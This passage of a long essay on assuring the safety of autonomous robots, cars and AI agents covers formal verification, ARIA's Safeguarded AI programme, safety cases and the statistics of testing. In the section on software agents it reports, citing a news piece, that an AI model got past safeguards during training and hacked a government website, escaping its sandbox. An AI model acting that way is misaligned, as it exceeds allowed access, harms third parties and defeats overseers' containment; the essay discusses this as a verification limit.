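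This is a sensible design, but the backup still has to know where people are. The examples also require a lot of modelling that nobody has done yet. For a household robot that fetches things and keeps people from harm, the proposal describes the world model as the varied layouts and tasks of homes, plus constraints on the robot's behaviour. It gives no method for representing a toddler or a pan of hot oil mathematically.

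### What a proof leaves out

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) is the best-known critique. Dickson mainly argues that the world can rarely be reduced to rules. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, he writes, and even if they did, it would be very hard to get models and data accurate enough for a prover to derive strong guarantees. He says engineers and applied mathematicians have understood such limits for decades, and he finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification for AI safety have mostly dismissed them.

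The proposal concedes part of this. The most ambitious world models it discusses would be simplifications proved faithful to the basic laws of physics, which it says would take immense computation. It adds that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on the state of human cells, which nobody can deduce from physical laws alone.

Whether a safety proof is feasible depends on how much of the world it has to model. One of the proposal's examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If "certain pathogens" means a list of sequences, the proof only has to compare strings of letters, which looks feasible. A more ambitious synthesiser would reject any sequence that could help someone make something harmful, and proving that it did so would require a model of how molecular structure leads to disease. In *Formal Verification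 is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, the speaker describes modelling biology well enough for such proofs as wildly beyond the state of the art. People don't know what much of human RNA does, for instance. Similarly, it is easier to prove that a robot never leaves a marked area than that it never hurts anyone.

**Initial conditions.** Suppose that errors in predicting some process double every second. A measurement accurate to 1 millimetre then gives a prediction that is off by about 1 metre after ten seconds. Predicting another ten seconds ahead with the same accuracy requires an initial measurement about a thousand times more accurate. Some processes are more stable, and a short prediction horizon limits the growth in error. Conservative sets also help, because a limit on walking speed makes the uncertainty about a pedestrian's position grow steadily rather than exponentially. Neither method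 works if the initial measurement misses the pedestrian.

Specifications can fail even when the model is right. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, stresses that a system can do harm while meeting its specification. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example of a rule that a driverless car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make any other road user travelling at a legal speed accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. The rule is precise enough for a proof, but a car that obeyed it could still pull out in front of a speeding motorcyclist, because the rule protects only road users travelling at legal speeds.

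Other goals depend on terms, like "pedestrian", that have no formula, and *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, notes that formal verification often cannot handle such goals. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. People disagree about what counts as harm, and whether advice is harmful depends on the person who follows it. A measurable substitute may go wrong once a capable system optimises for it. For example, a robot rewarded for having few recorded collisions might learn to avoid places where collisions are recorded.

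Defenders of the proposal reply that this objection applies to every approach, since any strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the real world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage, because a regulator can challenge "pedestrians move at up to 2.5 metres per second" but can't find a stated assumption to challenge in a network's weights. Still, approaches differ in which beliefs they need. A team that drives a robot through the streets for a year samples the actual grip of the paving stones without having to assume a value for friction, although the sample may go out of date.

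Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI capable of carrying out elaborate dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This seems too quick, because an agent's ability to act effectively doesn't show that anyone could write a model that sets a sound limit on everything that might happen. An agent needs to find only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every way harm could occur. Agents also rely on correction as much as on prediction. For example, a driver who misjudges a bend can turn the wheel a little further.

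Supporters grant that engineers seldom use formal methods today, and that this is some evidence of difficulty. They expect AI to increase their use by making proofs easier to produce and attackers more dangerous. Easier proofs would help most where the model is already good, but would help little with determining actual conditions, such as whether a street has ice on it.

### The assumptions behind 321 guarantees

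The assumptions behind published guarantees can be counted. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) surveyed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery. Of these, 43 were about verification, 36 about control and 25 about runtime assurance. The researchers identified each guarantee and its stated or implied assumptions, then sorted them into categories developed from the papers. They left out trivial or untestable assumptions, such as that the environment "behaves reasonably".

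They found 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions. They express the relation between the two as

$$(m,x \models \hat{G}) \;\wedge\; (u \models A) \;\Rightarrow\; (w,e \models G),$$

where $\models$ means "satisfies". If the model $m$, with its data $x$, satisfies the abstract guarantee $\hat{G}$, and the whole combination $u$ of model, data, machine and surroundings satisfies the assumptions $A$, then the real machine $w$ in its real environment $e$ satisfies the operational guarantee $G$. A proof establishes the first condition. Whether the second holds is a question about the world.

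The most common assumptions were about the model. Safety was the most common guarantee, but it often held only if the system started within stated conditions. For the parcel robot, that would mean a proof that it always stops in time if it doesn't start too close. Papers often left assumptions about sensing and perception vague and rarely stated what they assumed about neural networks, though these assumptions matter most on a street. Li and colleagues want authors to spell out and test them, and to state how much a guarantee depends on the starting conditions.

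The survey doesn't test how often the assumptions hold in service, and its 104 papers are a selection, not a random sample. It also leaves out work on security and on interaction with people, where the environment is most likely to violate the assumptions. Still, each added assumption is another way for a guarantee to fail, and the papers average about four each. If each of four assumptions holds on 99.9% of days, at least one could fail on as many as four days in a thousand, and the guarantee would be void on those days even if the proof were correct.

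### What ARIA's programme has shown so far

Dalrymple had a chance to try these ideas at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. ARIA's £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

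The programme has since changed direction twice. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained why the agency had cancelled an £18 million award for a dedicated machine-learning team. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought ordinary commercial models would soon acquire many of the abilities the team was meant to build. ARIA put the money into software tools for modelling and proof, and widened their scope from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and other areas.

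ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, now directs the programme, and Dalrymple advises it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

By late 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks what they build. The programme's main published example from a physical domain concerns pharmaceutical supply chains. A team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test tools. ARIA has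 not yet presented an autonomous machine that works in an open environment under a guarantee of this kind.

Ammann cites an earlier DARPA programme, HACMS, as evidence that the approach can work. Its verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter with a crew. This is impressive evidence about software security, but a proof that intruders cannot take over a helicopter's software doesn't show that the helicopter will avoid power lines.

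ARIA said it made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence. It didn't conclude that physical settings can't be modelled. "Robotics in human environments" is still on Ammann's list of possible applications, and ARIA's *Funded projects* describes theory teams who hope to "soundly over approximate" a wide range of domains. Without the second round, though, the programme will provide less evidence about streets and homes than it first promised. Ammann also expects that as machines take over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit.

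### Are software agents an easier case?

An AI agent that works only on a computer seems to avoid many of these difficulties. People designed its environment, so the rules exist in writing. The starting state is a set of files that a program can read exactly and engineers can copy, reset and run again. One of the proposal's examples is translating a program from one language to another, with the specification that both versions behave the same way. An engineer might also prove that an agent never deletes a file outside one folder, whatever instructions it receives.

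The advantage shrinks as the agent's work comes to involve other people. A model of the computer is enough to check that an agent "never deletes a file outside this folder", but checking that it "never deletes a file that someone needs" also requires a model of the people who use the files. An agent that handles email or browses the web reads text from strangers, some of whom want to mislead it. Software also runs on physical hardware, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting that hardware.

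Developers therefore usually test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from everything else. That separation failed in 2026. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing, and that an OpenAI model got past safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. A proof that an agent could do no harm inside its sandbox would not have covered that website, because a model of the sandbox would not include it. The proof would assume that nothing gets out, which depends on software, hardware and how people set them up, and a capable agent may be more likely than an ordinary program to violate that assumption. Engineers can at least work on making it hold. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading candidate for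 a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall, though its proof would still depend on someone routing all the traffic through it.

Engineers can also restrict what the agent is for. Khlaaf argued in 2023 that nobody could properly assess the risks of general-purpose models because nobody had defined their operating conditions, and proposed giving them ODDs like those of driverless cars. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea for agents built on language models. It defines the ODD as a certified set of world states with five dimensions: the physical layout, what the sensors can perceive, the context (such as time of day), who has authorised what, and social norms such as privacy. Within the ODD, an "autonomy envelope" sets how independently the agent may act, which actions and tools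 it may use, and how long it may run before a check.

Their example is a care robot that a caregiver asks to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. One layer of software checks the plan against the request and the care home's rules before the robot uses its sensors. A second uses sensor data to decide whether the robot is inside its ODD. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor. A third controls safety while the robot moves. Each layer relies on the one before it and offers a probability rather than a proof. If each meets its guarantee on 99.9% of tasks, all three do so on at least 99.7%, so a robot doing 100 tasks a day might have a failure about every three days in the worst case.

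Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a good way to estimate such probabilities from an agent's runs, which aren't independent, or to keep the guarantees valid as conditions drift. The second layer also checks the ODD using the robot's own estimate of its surroundings. If the robot mistakes Room 15 for Room 12, the check can pass and the robot will enter Room 15.

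## The view that assurance should be an argument revised throughout service

Every guarantee so far can lapse when conditions drift, so some engineers conclude that a guarantee given once, before service, is the wrong aim. They would put a machine into limited service with a stated level of confidence that it is safe, monitor whether the reasons for that confidence still hold, and correct both the machine and the safety argument when they don't.

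The case for this view starts from the pessimists' premise that nobody can list all the conditions on a street. If so, the list that a certifier approves is incomplete on the day of approval and probably worse a year later. Many of the missing conditions will turn up only in service, and safety then depends on how much harm each one does before somebody finds it and fixes the system.

Suppose that 500 parcel robots each work ten hours a day, and that a condition nobody thought of makes them injure someone once in a million hours. That is one injury every 200 days, or about 18 in ten years. If the same condition causes 100 near misses for every injury, the fleet has a near miss every two days. If the company notices the first near miss and fixes the fault ten days later, the public is exposed for about 12 days and the expected number of injuries falls from about 18 to 0.06, even though the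 robots were just as dangerous on the first day.

The calculation assumes that there are warning signs before the hazard causes harm, that the company records near misses, and that the repair works. Monitoring cannot prevent a death that is itself the first sign of a fault.

This view also changes the safety case's top claim from "this robot is safe" to "this robot, together with the people who monitor and repair it, keeps the risk below a stated level". If two hospitals bought identical robots but only one read its incident reports, that hospital would have the stronger safety case.

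### Provisional verification

In 2020, Topcu and colleagues described the change as a move away from "design, verify, and deploy". A formal proof relies on knowledge of the system and its environment, and that knowledge changes during operation when a machine learns and adapts. They therefore proposed that engineers verify a design provisionally, then keep re-validating its assumptions and revising the design.

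The parcel robot's braking proof assumes that the brakes slow the robot by at least 1.5 metres per second squared. Under the old approach, engineers measure the braking before deployment and file the proof, whereas under the new one the robot keeps measuring its braking and reports any figure below 1.5. A reading of 1.2 would lengthen the stop from 1.05 to 1.24 metres, still within the 2 metres that the sensors cover, so engineers could issue a revised proof. If the braking fell below about 0.66, the robot could no longer stop within that range and would have to travel more slowly.

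Gentle stops don't show how hard the robot could brake, so even this simple check would require it to brake sharply now and then on an empty stretch of pavement.

### Shrinking the unsafe areas

The car industry uses ISO 21448 to look for hazards that designers missed. BSI, the British standards body, explains that this standard complements ISO 26262, which covers system failures. ISO (2022) divides driving scenarios into four areas, shown here with illustrative examples.

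| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | Following a car on a dry road | An odd-looking trailer that nobody tested but the car would handle well |
| **Unsafe** | Low sun that dazzles the camera | Before the Cruise accident, a pedestrian thrown under the car by another vehicle |

Engineers shrink the area of known unsafe scenarios by changing the system or restricting its use, for example by adding radar or forbidding driving into low sun. They then test whether the change worked. To shrink the unknown area, they search for unsafe scenarios using analysis, simulation and driving on real roads. Each discovery moves a scenario from unknown to known, so the list of known hazards grows when the search succeeds.

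According to *Automotive Industry Insights*, from the automotive standards association ASAM, developers need evidence that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unknown, unsafe ones. Nobody can measure the set of unknown scenarios directly, so "sufficiently unlikely" is open to Burton and McDermid's objection to "few". The set can also grow even if the car doesn't change. When rental scooters arrive in a city, they create scenarios that the car's developers never examined, so the search for unknown scenarios has to continue after launch.

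### SACE, stage by stage

Engineers still need a first version of the argument before they can revise it. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method, developed at the University of York, for building one. The method has eight stages, and each produces evidence and a part of the safety case. Several of the examples involve a robot that delivers packages in an office, and the method would work much the same way for a robot that carries medicines and linen in a hospital.

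1. **Operating context.** Engineers define what the robot does by itself, its ODD and the scenarios it may meet. The detail matters: "door" is too vague, because lidar may not detect a glass one.
2. **Hazardous scenarios.** They examine each decision the robot makes and find the combinations of situation and decision that could cause harm.
3. **Safe operating concept.** They write rules for the robot's behaviour that would make those scenarios acceptably safe, such as the distance it must keep from people.
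4. **Safety requirements.** They translate the rules into requirements for the sensors, software, brakes and other parts.
5. **Design.** They justify the claim that the chosen design can meet those requirements.
6. **Hazardous failures.** They look for dangerous failures that the design itself introduces, and add measures against them.
7. **Operation outside the context.** They show that the robot can recognise when it is leaving its ODD and stay acceptably safe beyond it.
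8. **Verification.** They gather evidence that the robot and its subsystems meet the requirements.

Engineers working on one stage often have to return to another. For instance, a new sensor mast might make the robot easier to tip over, which adds a hazard for them to consider in the second stage.

That stage is the most distinctive. When an object lies in its path, the robot can carry on, slow down, go round it or stop. Engineers assess each option against both what is really there and what the robot's software has detected. If the software misses an object and the robot carries on, it will hit the object. Stopping for a real object can also be unsafe, because the robot may obstruct other people, such as those running to a cardiac arrest in a hospital.

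The list of scenarios for an urban street will never be complete, so Hawkins and colleagues want engineers to show that the missing part is small, partly by checking the list against data from machines already in the field. Their method takes a definition of "sufficiently safe" as given. It covers only work done before deployment, so the operator needs another way to tell when the initial argument it produces has gone wrong.

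### Indicators and defeaters

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case but does not set a pass mark for driving performance. Philip Koopman led the drafting. The standard also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each attached to a claim in the case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is false or at least doubtful, even if nobody has been hurt. For the claim that a robot detects people at least 2 metres away, the indicator could be the share of people it first detects at a shorter distance.

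Indicators are useful only to the extent that the machine can detect its own mistakes. *Science of Safe AI* identifies the lack of ground truth during operation as a limit on run-time monitoring. For some tasks, the correct answer becomes available soon afterwards. The National Academies point out that a few seconds after a system predicts the path of a car or pedestrian, it can compare the prediction with the path they took. Missed detections are harder to count. A person who first appears in the data half a metre away in an empty corridor was probably missed earlier, but a person the robot passes without ever detecting does not appear in its records.

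Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, deals with doubts about the argument itself. It builds on a notation of claims, arguments and evidence, which *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) applied to an experimental driverless vehicle. The notation allows five kinds of step: making a vague claim precise, dividing a claim into parts, replacing it with a claim about something equivalent, calculating or proving it, and supporting it directly with evidence. Side claims explain why each step is valid.

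A defeater is a reason why some part of the assurance case might be wrong. It can concern the evidence ("the trial involved only staff, who knew to step aside"), a claim ("the robot hit someone yesterday") or a step in the reasoning ("every part works separately, but not together"). Engineers record each defeater in the case and have to refute it, repair the case, or accept the remaining doubt and explain why it is tolerable. They are supposed to look for defeaters from the beginning, not only after an accident.

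### A safety case for a hospital robot

Suppose a hospital wants a delivery robot that travels at 1 metre per second. The top claim is that the robot is acceptably safe in the corridors of one building. The robot's makers divide this claim into four sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence before service | Indicator in service |
|---|---|---|
| The robot detects anyone in its path at least 2 metres away | 3,000 trial encounters without a miss | Share of people it first detects closer than that |
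| It then stops within 0.7 metres | Brake tests with a full load on wet and dry floors | Distance covered in each emergency stop |
| If it does touch someone, the contact does not injure them | Force measurements at the bumper | Number of bumper contacts |
| It does not obstruct emergency staff | Drills with a resuscitation trolley in every corridor | Minutes spent stationary in corridors |

A side claim justifies the division: the robot can hurt people only by hitting them or by getting in their way.

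In the third month, a patient is walking down a corridor with a drip stand at arm's length. The robot correctly detects the patient and the stand as two obstacles 90 centimetres apart. Because the robot is 60 centimetres wide, it steers between them, catches the drip line and pulls the needle out of the patient's arm.

All four sub-claims are still true, and none of the indicators has changed. The robot detected the patient in good time, had no need to stop, touched nobody with its bumper and did not block the corridor. The engineers learn of the accident because a nurse reports it. The side claim has failed, since the robot can also hurt people by pulling on something attached to them.

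The hospital confines the robot to service corridors that day. The engineers add the new hazard and look for others like it, such as oxygen tubes and guide dog leads. They change the software so that it treats a person and any object within 2 metres of that person as one obstacle, test this with staged encounters, and add an indicator that counts how often the robot passes between a person and such an object.

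The brake tests and force measurements remain valid because nothing they depend on has changed. But the robot now waits more often instead of squeezing past, so it spends more time standing in corridors. The drills no longer represent its behaviour, and the engineers have to repeat them before it returns to the wards.

The written argument helped the team find what else the repair affected, but it didn't prevent the accident. A nurse at the first hazard meeting might well have thought of drip lines, so the plan to revise the argument later doesn't justify a less thorough first version.

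### The research agendas

Three recent agendas ask for much of what this approach still lacks, although only one makes continuous assurance a central theme.

In 2025 the National Academies listed ten research gaps, without ranking them. They range from specifying training data and building benchmark datasets to calibrating uncertainty and verifying networks. The gap closest to this view is how to evaluate the whole system in its setting. The Academies found little in the research literature, standards or engineering practice about evaluating systems with learned components once they are integrated or in operation. Researchers have concentrated on performance in expected conditions and have started to study slight departures from them, but have largely neglected recovery from the unexpected. Overall, the Academies concluded that safe use of machine learning needs a new engineering discipline.

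Participants in the National Science Foundation's workshop of February 2025 gave priority to design. They wanted people creating learning algorithms to make safety a primary objective alongside accuracy, and called for definitions of safety that suit each context. *Science of Safe AI* does not discuss safety cases, but it describes the methods behind statistical guarantees as brittle when the inputs shift, which is a reason to revise a safety case.

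Farrell and colleagues describe assurance and certification as perhaps the field's most prominent challenge, because existing standards suit neither adaptive systems nor open environments. They want monitors and tests to update the assurance case while the system operates. They also single out the verification of camera-based perception as a focus for the coming years.

All three call for shared benchmarks, better treatment of changing conditions, and closer work between machine-learning researchers and safety or verification engineers. The Academies see the greatest need in building a discipline, the NSF workshop in designing for safety from the start, and Farrell and colleagues in assurance that regulators will accept. Researchers wrote all three, at least partly to guide future research, so they could be expected to recommend a lot of it.

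Farrell and colleagues expect standard templates for evidence within ten years, reusable patterns for assurance cases in ten to twenty, and self-verifying systems and broad regulatory acceptance in more than twenty. York has already published patterns, so the ten-to-twenty-year estimate may be too cautious, or it may refer to patterns that work across many industries. Driverless cars already carry passengers, and their operators have to revise their assurance arguments without most of these tools.

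### Objections and replies

Critics say safety cases invite confirmation bias, because a company that has to argue its product is safe will look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this criticism in 2011 and proposed that analysts try to show that a system is unsafe. The standard example of a bad safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, and that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined the work.

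Defeaters are meant to address this by giving engineers the job of looking for what is wrong. They improve on a format that has no place for doubt, but a team can fill a case with trivial defeaters and refute every one, so it matters a lot who does the looking. An assessor who gains nothing from the launch is more likely to find the drip line than an engineer whose bonus depends on launching.

A second difficulty is that nobody has a good way to calculate the level of confidence this view is meant to provide. Suppose the makers of the hospital robot are 95% confident in each of their four sub-claims. If their doubts are independent, they should be about 81% confident that all four are true. If the doubts all come from one worry, such as a faulty test rig, the figure could be 95%. In the worst case, it is 80%. None of these figures includes doubt about the side claim, which was the part that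 failed.

Bloomfield and Rushby would first check that the argument is sound, and use numbers mainly to judge how much each piece of evidence is worth. One measure compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

$$\log\frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}.$$

Suppose a safe robot passes a certain test 99% of the time and an unsafe one passes 60% of the time. Someone who was 50% confident that a robot was safe should be only 62% confident after it passes. If an unsafe robot passed just 1% of the time, a pass would justify 99% confidence. The measure helps counter confirmation bias because it makes engineers ask whether an unsafe robot would have passed too. But the inputs are still judgements, so the "stated level" is often an expert's opinion expressed as a number.

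People also dispute whether learning in service is fair, because the public bears the early risk. Hawkins and colleagues observe that the people who accept a risk are often not those exposed to it. For example, a car's engineers judge whether its risk is acceptable on behalf of its passengers and everyone else on the road. Unlike patients in a drug trial, pedestrians are not asked for their consent.

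Topcu and colleagues reply that regulators can permit calculated risks, since complete assurance is impossible without deployment at scale. In practice, this means relaxing restrictions step by step. This is reasonable if someone independent decides on each step and the company has to publish its failures. It is weaker if the company decides alone, because the company receives the revenue from a larger fleet while others bear much of the risk.

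Bloomfield and colleagues think that evidence from trials and experience is unlikely to be enough by itself, especially once security matters. A year without an attack is weak evidence of what an attacker could do. They also warn against leaving assurance until late in development. Replacing the sensors on 500 robots costs much more than revising an argument, and developers who work out how far people need to trust the machine only as they go along may end up with a design that they cannot scale up or, at the extreme, cannot deploy at all.

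Finally, each software update weakens the evidence gathered before it. The National Academies warn that small changes to data, model parameters or configuration can have very large effects on a system's behaviour. An update can also fail because of the ordinary code around a neural network. Bloomfield and colleagues found that YOLO, a widely used open-source vision program, lacked some checks, so it could load incorrect but plausible-looking weights.

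Defenders can point to the hospital robot, where the structure of the argument showed which evidence the update affected. This works well when the parts are separate, as when a new map has no effect on the brakes. It works badly for a retrained neural network, because getting better at detecting drip stands may make it worse at detecting wheelchairs, and nothing in the argument records that connection. The makers can rerun every recorded encounter through the new network, but the recordings cannot show how people would have reacted to a robot that behaved differently.

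Correcting faults therefore leaves the makers with less experience of the current software. If they fix each fault within a week, they always have a better robot but only a few days' experience of it. They could freeze the software for a year to accumulate more evidence, but that evidence would be about a robot whose known faults they had left in place.

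## How much testing and experience can establish

The four views first disagree over whether testing can make up for incomplete understanding. Pessimists hold that it cannot. Engineers who would revise the safety argument in service rely on experience to reveal what the designers missed. Even a proof against a world model may need figures from tests, such as the parcel robot's one missed person in 200,000 crossings. Statistics gives a fairly well-settled answer to how much a clean record establishes when neither the machine nor its conditions change.

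### The rule of three

Suppose a machine fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability that it runs for $n$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda n}$. If it has just done so, we can ask how high $\lambda$ could be before such a clean run would have been a 1-in-20 fluke:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ failure-free hours, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$ per hour. For a robot that has run for 3,000 hours without hurting anyone, that bound is one injury per 1,000 hours. Showing a rate below $10^{-9}$ per hour with the same confidence would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby give a figure of 115,000 years, which is about a billion hours and by the same reasoning supports only 63% confidence.

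Two papers from 1993 are the classic sources of this argument. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a stricter target, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for the first failure would be 1.14 million years with one copy of the system on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They thought few budgets would cover more than ten copies.

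Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how long a machine is likely to keep going after $t_0$ hours without a failure. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that it survives another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

Setting $t = t_0$ gives a probability of one half, so a long run without failure gives only even odds of another as long, and one chance in ten of a run nine times as long. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, applies this to airliners. Manufacturers can test a new type for about $10^5$ hours, but the whole fleet will fly for about $10^9$ hours. If the tests produce no failures, the formula gives the fleet about a one in 10,000 chance of flying those hours without one.

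Airliners do much better than that, so confidence in them must come mainly from somewhere else. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that assurance of very high reliability has to start with a strong and well-founded belief in it. In one of their examples, an engineer wants an even chance of a million hours without failure but will test for only a thousand. She essentially has to believe the system has that chance before the test starts.

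Testing redundant versions of a program separately does not solve this problem, because someone must still show that they rarely fail together, as with a guard's second channel. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two versions fail together 1,000 times more often than if they were independent, yet a century of testing would probably show no joint failure. They also describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

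Fixing faults as they appear helps, but with diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that show up often tend to be found first, which leaves the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only evidence that it hasn't may be another long run without failures.

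For similar reasons, a fall in the number of times human drivers take over from a driverless car is a poor basis for a safety claim. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) consider such trends useful for planning but unsuitable for deciding whether a car is safe.

### What a fleet of cars can reach

The target for cars is much less demanding than for aircraft. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a failure to show with 95% confidence that they match human drivers. If $R$ is the probability of completing a mile without a failure, then $n$ failure-free miles give confidence $C = 1 - R^n$, which is the rule of three in another form. The table applies this formula to the 2013 human rates they used. The last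 column assumes 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 9 weeks |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 4 weeks |

The estimated death rate for 2025, 1.10, gives almost the same distance. But these are minimum distances, because even an excellent car will be involved in some accidents. If one person dies during the test, the distance required for deaths rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles.

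Measuring the rate takes much longer than setting a limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. If a company's cars had a true death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer at 95% confidence.

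People still dispute what these figures mean. In 2016, Peter Bishop, a specialist in software reliability, observed that 100 cars could match the human crash rate with a year of ordinary driving. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that the cars would have to meet the same conditions as the human drivers, and just as often. A car that avoids snow and motorways needs to be compared with human driving that also excludes them.

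On the same mailing list in December 2025, Derek Jones asked why anyone would assume only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, answered that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow a car into mass operation, not whether one already in mass operation had proved safe.

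Fleet size explains why the human level is within reach of road experience and the aviation level is not. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would drive the 275 million miles needed for the human level in 22 months. At 30 miles per hour, it would accumulate only 5 million hours a year, so the 3 billion hours needed for the aviation level would take 600 years. A million such cars could do it in under two years, but if they turned out to be only as safe as human drivers, about 550 people a year would die during the test. A company could not find out whether its cars met the aviation target without exposing the public to the risk that they fell short. The software would also have to stay essentially the same throughout.

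Testing cannot support a claimed failure rate as low as $10^{-9}$, but experience with a fleet of a few thousand cars can support the claim that they are as safe as human drivers, if conditions and software do not change.

### What open environments add

Conditions on a street change. Strigini reports Koopman's objection that it is normally wrong to assume that the system and its setting stay the same. Strigini accepts this but still finds a calculation based on that assumption useful, because a claim that fails even under the best possible conditions is certainly too optimistic.

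An open environment also contains situations that the machine has yet to meet. Their share can be estimated, surprisingly, from the ones it has met. The method is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If $n$ is the number of observations and $N_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once, then

$$P(\text{next observation is of a new type}) \approx \frac{N_1}{n}.$$

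To see why, suppose we pick one past observation at random. It would have been new to somebody who had seen all the others if its type appears only once in the record, and this is true of $N_1$ of the $n$ observations.

Suppose the parcel robot has recorded 100,000 encounters, and engineers have sorted them into types such as "adult walking towards the robot" and "dog on a long lead". Sixty types appear only once, including a runaway pram and a man carrying a mirror. The estimated probability that the next encounter will be of an unseen type is $60/100{,}000$, or 0.06%. At 200 encounters a day, the robot will meet an unseen type about every eight days.

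Most new things are harmless. If the robot injures someone in one of every 1,000 encounters with a new type, novelty adds a risk of $6 \times 10^{-7}$ per encounter, or about one injury every 23 years for this robot and one every 17 days for a fleet of 500.

The estimate depends on how engineers sort encounters into types. An engineer who files the mirror under "pedestrian with object" will count fewer types seen once than one who gives it its own type. The broader category groups the mirror with shopping bags, although a mirror might confuse the robot's lidar and a shopping bag would not. New types may also remain even when the count of types seen once is zero. If a thousand unseen types each occur once in a billion encounters, the robot will probably record none of them in its first 100,000 encounters, yet together they occur once in a million.

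Koopman has long stressed that many individually rare events can add up to a substantial risk. In each of two hypothetical cities, a driverless car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. The first city has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. A fleet drives a billion miles in each city, and its engineers fix every problem the first time it appears.

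In the first city, the fleet would have met each kind of surprise about ten times without the repairs, so the engineers have almost certainly found and fixed them all. In the second, they have made about 1,000 repairs, but 99% of the kinds have not yet occurred and the risk has fallen by only 1%. If the engineers made no repairs, they could tell which city the fleet was in by counting the kinds seen exactly once. There would be hardly any in the first city, but in the second they would make up nearly all the kinds recorded.

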